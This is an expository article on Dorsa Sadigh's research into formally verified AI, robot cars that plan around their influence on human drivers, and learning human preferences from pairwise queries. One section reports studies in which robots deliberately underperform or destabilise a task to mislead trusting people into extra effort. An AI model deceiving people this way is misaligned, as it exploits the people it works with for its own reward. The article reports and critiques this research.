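# Dorsa Sadigh on learning human preferences and safe human-robot interaction

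## Who Dorsa Sadigh is, and the case for formally verified AI

Dorsa Sadigh is a computer scientist at Stanford University who works on robots that learn from people and act safely around them. She earned a bachelor's degree in 2012 and a doctorate in 2017, both in electrical engineering and computer sciences at the University of California, Berkeley, according to *Dorsa Sadigh*, her biography at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Sanjit Seshia, who works on proving systems correct, and Shankar Sastry, a control theorist, co-chaired her doctoral committee. Towards the end of her doctorate, she also began working with Anca Dragan, who had just joined the Berkeley faculty and became a role model for her, as she recalls in Stanford Engineering's *Dorsa Sadigh*.

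Sadigh leads Stanford's Intelligent and Interactive Autonomous Systems Group (ILIAD), as she told Computer Vision News (2021). Her Stanford faculty profile, *Dorsa Sadigh*, lists her as associate professor of computer science and of electrical engineering, on partial leave from June 2025 to the end of May 2027. A third-party directory entry, LLMpeople's *Dorsa Sadigh*, also lists her as a visiting faculty researcher at Google DeepMind. Her HAI biography does not mention that role, and it remains unconfirmed.

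Most of her work concerns how a robot should act when a person's behaviour and wishes are part of the problem. In her dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh (2017) objected that engineers often treated people as moving obstacles to predict and avoid, when people are "intelligent agents with approximately rational strategies". A driver may slow down or speed up in response to an autonomous car in the next lane, so the car cannot predict the driver's behaviour first and then plan its own.

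### Rewards, and people who choose imperfectly

Sadigh describes the robot and the person with the same few concepts. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that a robot or car goes through. A reward function is a formula that scores a trajectory by how well it matches what someone wants. A driver's reward function might add points for speed and subtract them for leaving the lane or getting close to another car. A policy is the rule a robot uses to choose its next action from what it observes.

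The robot also needs a human model, a mathematical description of how a person chooses. If the model represents a driver as pursuing a reward function, researchers have to infer that function, because drivers cannot write it down. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by searching for a reward function under which the driver's recorded behaviour would have been a sensible choice.

Real drivers do not always pick the best option, even by their own lights. The noisily rational model allows for this by making better options exponentially more likely, but never certain:

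P(choice) ∝ exp(β × reward)

Suppose a driver can let a merging car in, which is worth 2 to her, or close the gap, which is worth 1. With β = 1, the two weights are e² ≈ 7.39 and e¹ ≈ 2.72, so she lets the car in with probability 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. That probability rises to 95% with β = 3 and falls to 50% with β = 0. β therefore also determines how much can be inferred from a single observation. Seeing her close the gap once is weak evidence of what she wants if β = 1, but much stronger evidence if β = 3.

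### Rules with a margin

The second half of the dissertation turns to guarantees. These require a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what a system must or must not do. Sadigh wrote many of hers in signal temporal logic, a language for rules about measured quantities over time. Take the rule "stay more than 2 metres away for the next 10 seconds". Writing d for the distance, it becomes

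G[0,10] (d > 2)

where G, for "globally", means at every moment of the interval. A trajectory either satisfies this or violates it, but the logic also allows a grade. Raman, Donzé and colleagues (2017), in *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, a paper that Seshia co-wrote, compute it by subtracting the threshold at each time step and taking the minimum. For a robot that measures its distance every two seconds:

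| Time (seconds) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (metres) | 5.0 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Distance minus 2 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The margin of satisfaction is 0.6 metres. If the robot had been 1.7 metres away at its closest sampled moment, the margin would have been −0.3 and the rule would have been broken. More complicated rules combine margins, with "and" taking the smaller of two and "or" and "eventually" taking the largest. Because the test only checks sampled moments, a robot that came to 1.9 metres at the fifth second would still pass. Raman and colleagues treat the relation between sampled and continuous time as outside the scope of their paper.

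A controller can use the rule as a constraint or the margin as a goal. At each step it plans a few seconds ahead, carries out only the first action, measures again and replans. The margin is now a common objective in robot control, as Ilyes, Brudermüller and colleagues (2025) observe in *Ro-To-Go! Robust Reactive Control with Signal Temporal Logic*, but its dependence on the past makes replanning harder. In the table, once the robot has come within 2.6 metres, nothing it does later can raise the margin above 0.6, so every continuation that stays at least that far away scores the same. Ilyes and colleagues score only the part of the trajectory still to come, and in simulation their controller outperformed one that used the traditional margin.

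All this assumes that the robot knows the distance. Sadigh and Kapoor (2015), in *Safe Control under Uncertainty*, dropped that assumption. Ashish Kapoor was at Microsoft Research, and the two proposed a probabilistic signal temporal logic in which a condition has to hold with a chosen confidence:

P(λ < 0) > 1 − ε

Here λ is negative when the robot is safe, such as 2 − d, and ε is the risk that the designer tolerates. If the sensor's estimate of the distance follows a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation σ, then 95% confidence requires m − 1.64σ > 2. The closest point in the table, 2.6 metres, passes when σ is 0.3 metres, because 2.6 − 0.49 = 2.11. It fails when σ is 0.5 metres, because the robot would then have to keep about 2.82 metres away. The robot must keep farther away when sensing is poorer. The required distance shrinks as measurements accumulate, because the method re-estimates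 the distribution at every step.

Their main example is a modelled quadrotor that has to take off, travel and land beneath a ceiling whose position it does not know. It senses a grid of points around itself, and a classifier uses them to estimate where free space ends. The first estimate put the ceiling too high, and a quadrotor that relied on it would have crashed. The optimisation took under two seconds per step in every example, which is slow for an aircraft.

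The guarantee is also narrower than "95% safe" suggests. The 95% applies to each time step separately, so if the errors at the six steps in the table were independent, the chance that all six hold could be as low as 74%. The method assumes that the rule holds beyond the planning horizon. The efficient version also requires bell-shaped uncertainty. Sadigh and Kapoor consider this a mild restriction because it covers a wide family of classifiers, but it seems less mild for people. A driver who will either yield or accelerate has two likely positions a second from now and is unlikely to be between them.

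### The argument for Verified AI

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system meets its specification. It has worked for some demanding software. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the example of seL4, a complete operating-system kernel that its developers checked against a formal specification. In July 2016, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry asked in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* what it would take to do this for systems that learn. They wrote the paper for a Carnegie Mellon workshop, revised it in October 2017 and published a longer journal version in 2022.

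Seshia and colleagues define Verified AI as AI with "strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness" against mathematical requirements. A verifier takes three inputs: a model of the system (S), a model of its environment (E), and the property to prove (Φ). It reports whether the system satisfies Φ in that environment and, if not, usually supplies a counterexample, a run of the system in which Φ fails. For a car with automatic emergency braking, Φ might be that the car always keeps a minimum distance from other objects. The researchers find that AI makes all three inputs hard to write down and also makes the proving harder.

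They begin with the environment. Verifiers of device drivers can let the environment do anything within loose limits, because a proof that covers more behaviour than can occur is still valid. But in rush-hour traffic, if other cars may do anything, some accident is always possible, and the verifier returns many counterexamples that no real driver would produce. Seshia and colleagues instead propose "introspective" modelling, which derives from the system itself the assumptions about the environment that would be enough to guarantee Φ. The car then checks those assumptions as it drives. In 2017 they reported that extracting such assumptions was feasible in simple cases and needed more research. The 2022 version says almost the same, which suggests slow progress on the idea the approach most depends on. It adds two principles, one for combining probabilities with worst-case reasoning and one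 for actively learning models of people before and during operation.

Specifying what a learned component should do is also hard. Nobody can write a formula for which arrangements of pixels are a pedestrian. Sadigh and her co-authors propose specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead, without fully defining what the vision component should do. A requirement that the car keep a minimum distance from other objects is easy to state, and engineers can work backwards from it to the perception errors that matter. By 2022 the proposal also included specifications that combine a yes/no verdict with a numerical score, as signal temporal logic does, and algorithms that infer specifications from data.

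The learned system itself is also hard to verify. The networks that the three used in 2022 had up to 60 million parameters, few by the standards of 2026 but already far too many to analyse directly. The 2017 paper recommends replacing a network with a simpler abstraction that a verifier can handle, and having the learner explain its predictions. The later version adds that testers should look for failures by varying meaningful features of a road scene, such as the colour of a car or the time of day, and rendering images from those, rather than by altering single pixels.

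Even with good models, verification may never finish. For systems that mix continuous motion with discrete modes, the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm settles every case. Seshia and colleagues therefore call for randomised and quantitative methods. One such method treats verification as optimisation and searches for the scenario with the smallest margin of satisfaction. A scenario with a negative margin is a counterexample, which is also useful as training data. Finding no counterexample raises confidence that the system meets its specification but doesn't prove it. In the 2022 version, they also call for proofs that engineers can assemble from separate proofs about components, though they acknowledge that this is awkward when one component, the perception system, has no specification.

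The last of the five challenges is to build systems that are correct by construction. The proposal pairs a learning algorithm with a checker that feeds back counterexamples until the learned component meets its specification. Seshia and colleagues doubt that this will suffice for autonomous driving, where they consider full synthesis "difficult, if not impossible". So they add protection at run time, with a simple, verified controller that takes over from a complex, unverified one when a monitor detects trouble.

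The five challenges thus remained from 2017 to 2022, while the number of principles for each grew from one to three. Berkeley Learn Verify, the project's website, now links to tools and industrial case studies. Two of the tools, VerifAI and Scenic, have been used on industrial driving and aerospace systems.

### What a proof leaves out

If the verifier answers yes, the result applies only to S, E and Φ as somebody wrote them down. In *Trustworthy AI*, Jeannette Wing applies the same scheme to a self-driving car among traffic, roads and pedestrians, and notes that the point of specifying the environment is to make the assumptions explicit. If real drivers do something that E excludes, the car may still crash even though the proof is valid.

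The property can be wrong too. Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues (2020) point out in *Formalizing and Guaranteeing\* Human-Robot Interaction* that the safest way for a car to merge onto a highway is to wait until no other vehicle is near. On a busy road, a car could meet a "no collisions" requirement by never merging. Similarly, a rehabilitation robot has to keep a patient upright without helping so much that the therapy loses its value, and it is not clear how to write "too much help" as a formula.

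People make the environment even harder to model. No car can be verified as safe if the model permits every physically possible human action. Cars can pass if the model permits only the actions that a learned reward function makes likely, but then the proof is only as reliable as that function. Seshia and colleagues concede that such a function depends on the features its designer chose and on the amount and quality of the data. Sadigh's dissertation includes a test of how far a driver can deviate from the model before a human-aware car becomes unsafe. The noisily rational model also gives every available action a nonzero probability, so a proof that uses it can bound the chance of an accident but will rarely rule one out.

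Their reply to all this is a run-time monitor that checks the assumptions the car's safety depends on, so the car can fall back on something simpler when one of them fails. This is a good answer for slow failures. Kress-Gazit and colleagues mention driver-assistance systems that track where a driver is looking and suggest a break at signs of sleepiness, and one crude model of people is enough for that. The answer is much weaker for fast failures, because when a neighbouring car swerves at close range, the monitor may detect the broken assumption when the backup controller has no safe action left. A monitor can also check only what sensors measure, which does not include intentions.

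Sadigh co-wrote the Kress-Gazit paper with fourteen others. It came out of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany and was published in a journal in 2021. The paper concedes the main objection, that verifying a complete human-robot system is "unrealistic". No model of a typical human exists, and people change in response to the robot, growing less cautious as they get used to it. A model that was accurate at the time of the proof can therefore become inaccurate because the robot has behaved well.

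Kress-Gazit and colleagues still want formal models, for the more modest reason that writing down the assumptions shows the limits of a guarantee and helps engineers build systems that fail gently when an assumption breaks. They rank techniques from most to least exhaustive: synthesis, design-time verification, run-time monitoring and testing. The less exhaustive techniques prove less but can handle more realistic systems, so in practice a project needs several. This seems the most defensible version of the case for Verified AI, though it doesn't promise a provably safe car.

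Stronger results are possible when the human side of the interaction is simple enough. In *Toward Achieving Formal Guarantees for Human-Aware Controllers in Human-Robot Interactions*, Schlossman, Kim and colleagues (2019) synthesised a controller for a Toyota robot that delivers work to a person and collects it. The controller provably meets its specification, which is to raise the worker's productivity without adding stress from a backlog. However, stress in the proof is a quantity in a model of workload, and whether an actual worker feels it has to be tested empirically.

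The field has not settled on a better way to represent people since then. According to a survey, *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), some researchers model the human as an adversary, some as a collaborator and some as an agent with uncertain behaviour, while others use no model and rely on the person's feedback. Assuming an adversary makes the robot cautious, while a guarantee that assumes a collaborator no longer holds when the person is distracted. The survey describes human-robot interaction as an area where formal synthesis "could have particularly strong impact", so that impact is still only a possibility ten years after the first version of the Verified AI paper.

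Sadigh's own group has largely turned from formal verification to other work. None of the titles from 2024 to 2026 in Stanford ILIAD's *Publications* mentions verification or temporal logic. Most concern robots that learn from demonstrations, the data for such learning, or models that connect vision and language to movement. A 2023 paper on robots that ask for help does offer guarantees, but they are statistical and concern how often the robot succeeds across many tasks.

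## Cars that plan around their effect on human drivers

In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry, Seshia and Dragan developed a planning method from the objection to treating drivers as moving obstacles. They argued that a car that only tries to stay out of the way is defensive and hard for other drivers to read. On a busy highway, a car that expects everyone in the next lane to hold their speed may never find a gap, whereas a human driver would edge over until somebody braked. The paper became the basis for most of Sadigh's later work on driving.

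### From recorded driving to a plan

The planner needs a reward function for the human driver. The researchers recorded people driving in a simulator and described each moment by a few features, such as speed, position in the lane and closeness to other cars. Inverse reinforcement learning then found the weights that best explained the driving:

r_H = w · φ(x, u_H, u_R)

Here x is the state of the road, u_H is the human's actions, u_R is the robot car's actions, φ is the list of features, and w is the list of weights. The weights are the same for every driver.

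The planner then has to predict how the driver will respond. Strictly speaking, the car and the driver are in a game in which neither knows the other's reward function. Sadigh gives two reasons in her dissertation for not solving that game: the computation is prohibitive, and people "do not solve games in everyday tasks when they are not playing chess". Her simplification makes the car the leader and the driver the follower. Over a short horizon, the driver can foresee what the car will do and picks her best reply:

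u_H*(x, u_R) = argmax R_H(x, u_R, u_H), taken over u_H

R_H is her reward added up over the horizon. The car chooses its own actions with that reply already inside its objective:

u_R* = argmax R_robot(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R)), taken over u_R

To improve a plan, the car has to know how her reply would shift if it changed the plan slightly. At her best reply, the slope of her reward is zero. Differentiating that condition gives

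∂u_H*/∂u_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ [∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R]

Suppose the car has moved a distance s into her lane, and her reward for driving at speed v is −(v − 1)² − s·v. Her best speed is then 1 − s/2, so it drops by half a unit for each unit the car moves into her lane. The formula gives the same slope, −½. The optimiser uses these slopes to improve the car's plan, but it finds only the best plan nearby. Like the temporal-logic controllers, the car replans after each action.

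In a made-up example, a car needs to merge into a lane where a human driver is approaching. The car's reward is 10 for merging ahead of her and 4 for waiting to merge behind her. Braking reduces her reward by 3. If the car merges ahead and she doesn't brake, the near-collision reduces each of their rewards by 20.

| Car's plan | Driver's reply | Car's reward | Driver's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge behind | Holds her speed | 4 | 0 |
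| Merge ahead | Holds her speed | −10 | −20 |
| Merge ahead | Brakes | 10 | −3 |

A planner that treats the human driver as a moving obstacle predicts that she will hold her speed. It scores waiting at 4 and merging at −10, so it waits, and it waits again if another car is close behind her. The 2016 planner predicts that she will brake, because braking scores −3 for her and holding her speed scores −20. It therefore scores merging at 10 and merges ahead of her.

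However, the planner considers only the driver's most likely response. If she brakes with probability p, merging ahead is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), which beats waiting only when p is above 0.7. If she is looking at her phone, p may well be lower. The noisily rational model doesn't solve this, because with β = 1 and a reward difference of 17, it still predicts that she will almost certainly brake. The model accounts for careless choices between options she has seen, but a distracted driver hasn't seen the car. Sadigh says that planning with probabilities and estimating each driver's style are necessary next steps.

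### Ten drivers in a simulator

The researchers tested the planner on ten people with at least two years' driving experience, who used a steering wheel and pedals in a simple two-dimensional simulator. In the control condition, the robot car's reward covered only its own speed and safety. In the experimental condition, the reward also included a term for a particular effect on the human driver.

One such term penalised the car for the person's speed. The car merged in front, and the drivers slowed down significantly compared with the control condition (p < 0.0001). Another rewarded the car when the person moved left or right. The car started ahead of the person in the same lane and blocked two lanes, and the drivers moved towards the remaining one. At an intersection, the car was rewarded if the person crossed first. It backed up slightly, and significantly more people went ahead of it (p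 < 0.0001). The optimiser produced this reversing without anyone programming it as a signal, presumably because the learned driver model keeps away from other cars and crosses sooner if it has more room.

The drivers' reactions went in the intended direction but did not match those of a simulated driver who followed the model perfectly. The experiment is good evidence that a car can influence people using a crude model of them, but much weaker evidence that traffic improves, since in one scenario slowing someone down was itself the goal. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues address this in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), where they report that the planner is also more efficient than one that treats the person as a moving obstacle. Both versions deal with one human driver at a time. Sadigh considers it unclear how even to formulate the problem for several drivers, who also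 react to each other.

### Nudging to learn who is paying attention

The companion paper, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, takes up the driver with the phone. The car starts with a belief b, a probability that she is attentive, and updates it according to how well each type of driver would explain what she does. Watching from its own lane may tell it little, because attentive and distracted drivers often behave alike when nothing happens. So the planner also gives the car a reward for finding out:

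r_robot = H(b_now) − H(b_next) + λ · r_goal

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The difference is the information gain, r_goal covers safety and progress, and λ sets the balance between information gain and r_goal.

For example, suppose the car's model gives equal odds that a driver is attentive or distracted, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the car nudges towards her lane, an attentive driver slows down 90% of the time and a distracted one 20% of the time. If she slows, the probability that she is attentive rises to 82%. If she doesn't, it falls to 11%. On average, 0.60 bits of uncertainty remain, so the nudge provides 0.40 bits of information. Staying in lane provides none, because both types of driver would drive on.

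In the study, eight drivers aged 21 to 26 either watched the road or played a game on a phone while the car nudged into their lane, braked in front of them or inched into an intersection. Averaged across the active planner and a passive one that only observed, the estimated probability that a driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. The active planner's estimates were significantly more accurate than the passive planner's for both groups. When the active planner judged a driver to be distracted, it returned to its lane, braked less sharply or reversed to make space.

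Braking in front of people to see whether they are looking may be most dangerous for those who aren't. The safety term limits this danger but depends on the same driver models. The researchers made the distracted model by lowering the weight on collision avoidance in the ordinary one, rather than deriving it from distracted drivers. They also assume that a driver's state stays fixed, though they concede that a defensive driver might become aggressive when a car probes her. They did not test whether people would accept being probed.

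### When the model of the driver is wrong

In *Interaction-Aware Planning*, a talk on autonomous driving, Sadigh (2020) described the trade-off between assuming that other drivers are adversaries and making narrower assumptions about them. A middle course is to trust the learned model and measure how much error the car can tolerate.

Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia (2019), in *Verifying Robustness of Human-Aware Autonomous Cars*, do this by supposing that the driver's true reward differs from the learned one by less than δ on every trajectory. They then search for the behaviour that is worst for the car but still optimal for some driver within that bound. Searching over all possible reward functions would be hopeless, but they prove that it is enough to search over actions that satisfy

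R_H(actions) > R_H* − 2δ

where R_H* is the learned reward of the predicted best reply. The factor of two arises because the true reward may be up to δ higher for what she actually does and up to δ lower for what the model predicted. If the predicted reply scores 10 and δ is 0.5, the car has to be ready for anything that scores above 9.

In two simulated driving scenarios, collisions became possible at δ = 0.11 and δ = 0.025. These figures are in units of reward, so they mean little until someone measures how wrong the model is. The researchers propose estimating the distribution of the model's errors by asking people which of two trajectories they prefer, then setting δ to a quantile of that distribution. This is quick to compute, but a quantile leaves out the largest errors, and a driver who looks away is likely to cause that kind of rare, large error. People's stated preferences may also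 differ from how they drive, as the researchers acknowledge.

Some errors are systematic, and more data won't fix them if the model has the wrong form. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, give the example of choosing between a certain $100 and an 80% chance of $130. The gamble is worth $104 on average, yet people tend to take the $100. The noisily rational model cannot predict this at any value of β, because it gives the option with the lower expected reward at most a 50% chance of being chosen.

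The alternative that Kwon and colleagues tested comes from behavioural economics and is called cumulative prospect theory. It keeps the exponential choice rule but changes what goes into it. Losses can count for more than equal gains, and a probability p enters as

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.6, a 5% chance has a weight of about 13%, so a small risk of something bad can dominate the decision.

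Kwon and colleagues asked 30 people online to imagine returning a rental car as a traffic light turns yellow. They would get a $500 ticket for running the red light, or a fine for lateness if they stopped. The researchers varied the chance of the light turning red (95% or 5%), the time limit, and how they conveyed the odds. Most people stopped in every condition, even though accelerating had the higher expected reward at 5%. Both models fitted people's choices about equally well at 95%, but the risk-aware model fitted far better at 5%.

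The risk-aware model's better fit is only limited evidence in its favor. The model has several extra parameters and contains the noisily rational model as a special case, so it should fit the same choices at least as well. The study also found that people were too cautious, but the dangerous error for a car turning left is to expect a driver to stop when she speeds up. Kwon and colleagues studied aggressive drivers only in simulation.

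Their test with a robot arm is more convincing because the prediction affected what the robot did. A person and the robot stacked cups into either a stable tower worth 20 points or an unstable one worth 105, which collapsed 80% of the time. The expected values are 20 and 21, so choosing the stable tower loses only one point on average. Most of the 50 people in an online version chose it. In the laboratory, ten people built it in 75% of trials, and the noisily rational robot, which predicted the other tower, often reached for the cup they wanted. With the risk-aware robot, they finished significantly faster and the arm travelled less far. The robot was given all the rewards and probabilities in advance, but a car on a public road would not have them. *Risk-Aware Planning and Control for Safety-Critical Human-CPS* (Mehr and Sadigh, 2024) extends the idea to games in which several risk-aware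 agents react to each other.

### From influence to manipulation

A robot with a better model of people can also exploit them more easily. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) studied a robot that knows both its own objective and the person's, while the person has to infer the robot's objective from its actions. In their example, the robot and the person set a table over two turns, and only one of them can carry plates on each turn. Each plate on the table adds 1 to both their rewards. Carrying n plates subtracts 0.2n² from the robot's reward or 0.25n² from the person's, depending on who carries them.

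| Robot's strategy | Robot carries | Person carries | Robot's reward | Person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Misleading | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

The robot brings one plate when it could bring two, which convinces the person that carrying is hard for it. She takes over, the robot gains 0.4, she loses 2 and the table ends up a plate short. Nobody wrote deception into the robot's reward function, but misleading her increases its reward because the function leaves out her effort and she assumes the robot is doing all it can.

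Suspicion alone does not protect her. If she has little idea how hard carrying plates is for the robot, she will conclude from the single plate that it is probably hard, even if she is fully rational and knows the robot may be acting strategically. But if she is already confident that carrying is easy for the robot, she treats the single plate as a bluff, and the robot does best by carrying all four. A trusting person with the same background knowledge is still fooled. So the protection Losey and Sadigh identify requires both a realistic idea of the robot's abilities and an awareness that it may be bluffing, and it is hard to expect both from someone who meets an unfamiliar car at an intersection.

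A designer could instead remove the incentive by counting the person's reward along with the robot's. The straightforward strategy then scores 6.4 and the misleading one 4.8. In the merging example, the car would still cut in under this rule, because 10 − 3 is more than 4. If waiting were worth 8, a selfish car would cut in, but a car that counted the driver's loss would wait. This seems a reasonable way to separate acceptable influence from exploitation, but it needs an accurate estimate of what the other driver wants, which is the planner's weakest part.

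Losey and Sadigh also tried a misleading strategy on ten volunteers, who balanced a simulated pendulum together with a robot. In some trials the robot deliberately unbalanced it at the start, following a simple rule inspired by the model. People put in significantly more effort, and the pendulum stayed upright for less of the time. They were about as confident that they understood this robot as the helpful one, but they wrongly believed that keeping the pendulum upright wasn't its goal. Losey and Sadigh see a use for this in rehabilitation, where a robot that helps too much leaves the patient passive. The patient's interests justify the deception in that case, but they don't justify a car misleading other drivers to shorten its own trip.

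### Her case for influence, and later work

In *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, an article for the National Academy of Engineering, Sadigh defends influence as an ordinary part of driving, since anyone who changes lanes in traffic starts to move over and relies on others to slow down. She criticises the industry for overlooking this and describes her own planners' behaviour as "more assertive, more efficient, and in many settings safer". The safety claim is harder to accept than the other two, because the driving studies above measured drivers' reactions and the accuracy of the car's estimates in a simulator, not accident rates. She does not discuss what should happen when the car's objective conflicts with the driver's, the case that she and Losey studied.

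The article also applies the argument to whole road networks shared by human-driven and autonomous cars. In simulation, the average delay in the best outcome with some autonomous cars that would take longer routes was a quarter of the delay in the worst outcome with selfish routing. Hierarchical game-theoretic planning, which Sadigh worked on with Jaime Fisac, Dragan and others, addresses the 2016 planner's short horizon by solving a simplified game further ahead and using the result to guide the detailed plan.

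Sadigh and her collaborators have also studied how people change as they get used to robots. Drivers are expected to change in this way around autonomous cars, according to a National Science Foundation award abstract reproduced by Grantome. Sadigh's team has trained robots to infer a partner's hidden strategy from earlier interactions and to choose actions that influence how that strategy changes. The team has also separated the skills a task requires from the conventions two partners develop, so that an agent can adapt to a new partner without relearning the task. In the team's work on gifting, learning agents could give each other part of their reward, which made them more likely to settle on risky cooperation that benefits everyone.

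More recent research has begun to examine how people experience such a car, which the 2016 studies left out. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) presents an evaluation framework with a case study, and draws on research into human awareness, socially aware robot navigation, external displays on cars and game-theoretic planning. The planner counts it as a success when a driver brakes for a merging car, but one cannot tell from her speed alone whether she found the manoeuvre normal or frightening.

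## Learning what people want from choices between two behaviours

A car that plans around other drivers can learn its model of them from recorded driving. But a recording only shows how someone drives, which may differ from how they want a robot to behave. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, cite research in which people wanted autonomous cars to drive less aggressively than they did themselves. Many people can't give a good demonstration at all with a robot arm that has seven joints. Scoring the robot's behaviour is no easier, because it isn't obvious what number to give a movement, as *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) notes.

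Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, proposed the simpler approach of asking people which of two trajectories they prefer. Each answer gives at most one bit of information, so the main task is choosing good queries.

### From answers to a reward function

As in the driving planner, a person's reward for a trajectory ξ is a weighted sum of features:

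R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ)

The driving task has four features: lane position, speed, heading and distance from other cars. The computer starts with a belief p(w) spread over all possible weights and updates it after each answer I:

p(w | I) ∝ p(I | w) · p(w)

The term p(I | w) comes from a noisily rational model of the person, so an answer makes conflicting weights less likely without ruling them out. Suppose a passenger is equally likely to care mostly about speed or mostly about keeping a distance. The computer shows her a fast trajectory and a cautious one. She would choose the fast one with probability 0.9 if she cares about speed and 0.2 if she cares about distance. These probabilities are the same as for the driver in the nudging example, so her answer shifts the belief by the same amount.

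The computer creates both trajectories itself. It searches over the starting positions, the other car's movements and two sequences of steering and acceleration, so that both trajectories obey the physics of the car. The search looks for the pair that maximises

min{ E[1 − p(first | w)], E[1 − p(second | w)] }

where E is the average over the current belief. Each term is the "volume" that an answer removes, meaning the share of the belief that disappears before the computer rescales what remains to add up to 1. If the passenger chooses the fast trajectory, 0.55 remains and 0.45 disappears. If she chooses the cautious one, 0.55 disappears. Nobody knows her answer in advance, so the query scores the smaller number, 0.45.

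The method chooses the best next query each time without planning ahead. The volume removed has diminishing returns, which limits how much this approach loses. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, restate the 2017 bound that, with ln(1/ε) times as many queries as the best possible strategy, the method removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume. To reach 90% of that strategy's volume, it needs at most about 2.3 times as many queries. The bound assumes that the search finds the best query every time, which is not guaranteed, and that people answer as the model predicts.

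In simulated driving, the 2017 method approached the desired reward function faster than methods that did not choose their queries actively or did not create new trajectories. Sadigh and her co-authors then tested it with people. In a later study by Bıyık and Sadigh, ten people each answered 150 queries from a faster version of the method. About 70 answers were enough to learn safe and sensible steering when the researchers fixed the car's speed.

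Most of the ten participants had very similar driving preferences, as people had in the earlier study. This may be because people agree about driving, but four features can also capture only a few differences between them. If no feature measures sudden braking, for example, a passenger who hates it would look like everyone else. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge that they chose the features by hand and say they plan to learn them instead. Two participants had unusual preferences. One preferred collisions to leaving the road, and the other regarded some collisions as near misses that were acceptable to keep up speed. The method can learn such preferences accurately, but a car that followed them would not be safe.

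### Queries that nobody can answer

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) show that volume removal can choose questions that are hard to answer. Suppose a robot is learning how fast a user wants it to reach for a plate, and any speed up to 10 metres per second seems equally likely. It might split the range in half by asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which are hard to tell apart. The researchers also prove that a query showing two identical trajectories gets the highest possible score. They think the method had worked in practice only because its search tends to get stuck on more useful queries before finding this one.

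The proof depends on the response model. It requires the probabilities of the two answers to add up to 1, as they do in the noisily rational model. With identical trajectories, each answer then has probability 0.5 and removes half the volume. But Sadigh, in *Interactive Learning in the Era of Large Models*, a set of lecture slides, presents the 2017 objective with a different update:

f(w) = min(1, exp(I · w · φ))

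Here φ is the difference between the two trajectories' features, and I is +1 or −1 depending on the answer. If the trajectories are identical, φ is zero, f is 1 for both answers, and no volume disappears. For the passenger's query, the three ways of scoring give:

| Query | Volume removed, probabilities adding to 1 | Volume removed, 2017 update | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast or cautious | 0.45 | 0.375 | 0.40 bits |
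| Two identical trajectories | 0.50 | 0 | 0 bits |

Bıyık and colleagues average over the two answers instead of taking the minimum, which raises 0.45 to 0.495 but leaves the identical pair ahead at 0.5. The flaw therefore exists in the version they analysed, but not in the update on Sadigh's slides. Bıyık and Sadigh describe that update as an approximation to speed up computation, so it seems to have prevented the problem by accident. Palan and colleagues, who used the same approximation, warn that the search can still settle on two trajectories that reveal little.

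The remedy in *Asking Easy Questions* is to maximise information gain:

gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

H is entropy, as it was for the nudging car. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the person's own uncertainty about her answer, averaged over the possible weights. The difference is 0.99 − 0.60, or about 0.40 bits, for the passenger's query. For identical trajectories it is 1 − 1 = 0, because she can only guess. The best query is therefore one whose answer the robot can't predict but the person can give easily.

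Bıyık and colleagues compared the two approaches with 15 people in simulations and 12 using a real Fetch robot, a mobile base with an arm. Each person answered 30 queries, half from each method, without knowing which method produced them. Participants found the information-gain queries easier to answer in every setting (p < 0.005). In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those queries (p < 0.05).

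The robot can use the same formula to decide when to stop asking questions. If the effort of answering is treated as equivalent to 0.3 bits, the robot should ask the 0.40-bit query and stop once its best remaining query would yield less than 0.3 bits. In simulation, adding an "about equal" option also reduced the number of wrong answers. But Bıyık and colleagues concede that which queries count as easy still depends on the model of the user. If the user is less sure of her answers than the model predicts, the robot will overestimate how much it learns from them.

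### Fewer queries, and people who disagree

With the original method, the person answering waited an average of 79.2 seconds for each query on the driving task. Bıyık and Sadigh reduced the average to 5.5 seconds per query by producing ten queries at a time. Their program sampled 500,000 pairs of trajectories in advance and kept the 200 most promising. It then repeatedly found the two most similar pairs and dropped the less informative one, until ten remained. Part of the reduction came from sampling in advance, which the original method did not do. Batches can require more answers, because the program can't use the answer to one query to choose the next in the same batch.

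Palan and colleagues reduced the number of answers needed by starting with a demonstration, which quickly narrows down the plausible weights, and then using preference queries to refine them. In simulation, one demonstration and ten queries did as well as queries alone did with 30 answers for driving, 35 for landing a spacecraft and 20 for reaching with a robot arm. On the arm task, where good demonstrations are hard to give, three demonstrations gave worse results than one.

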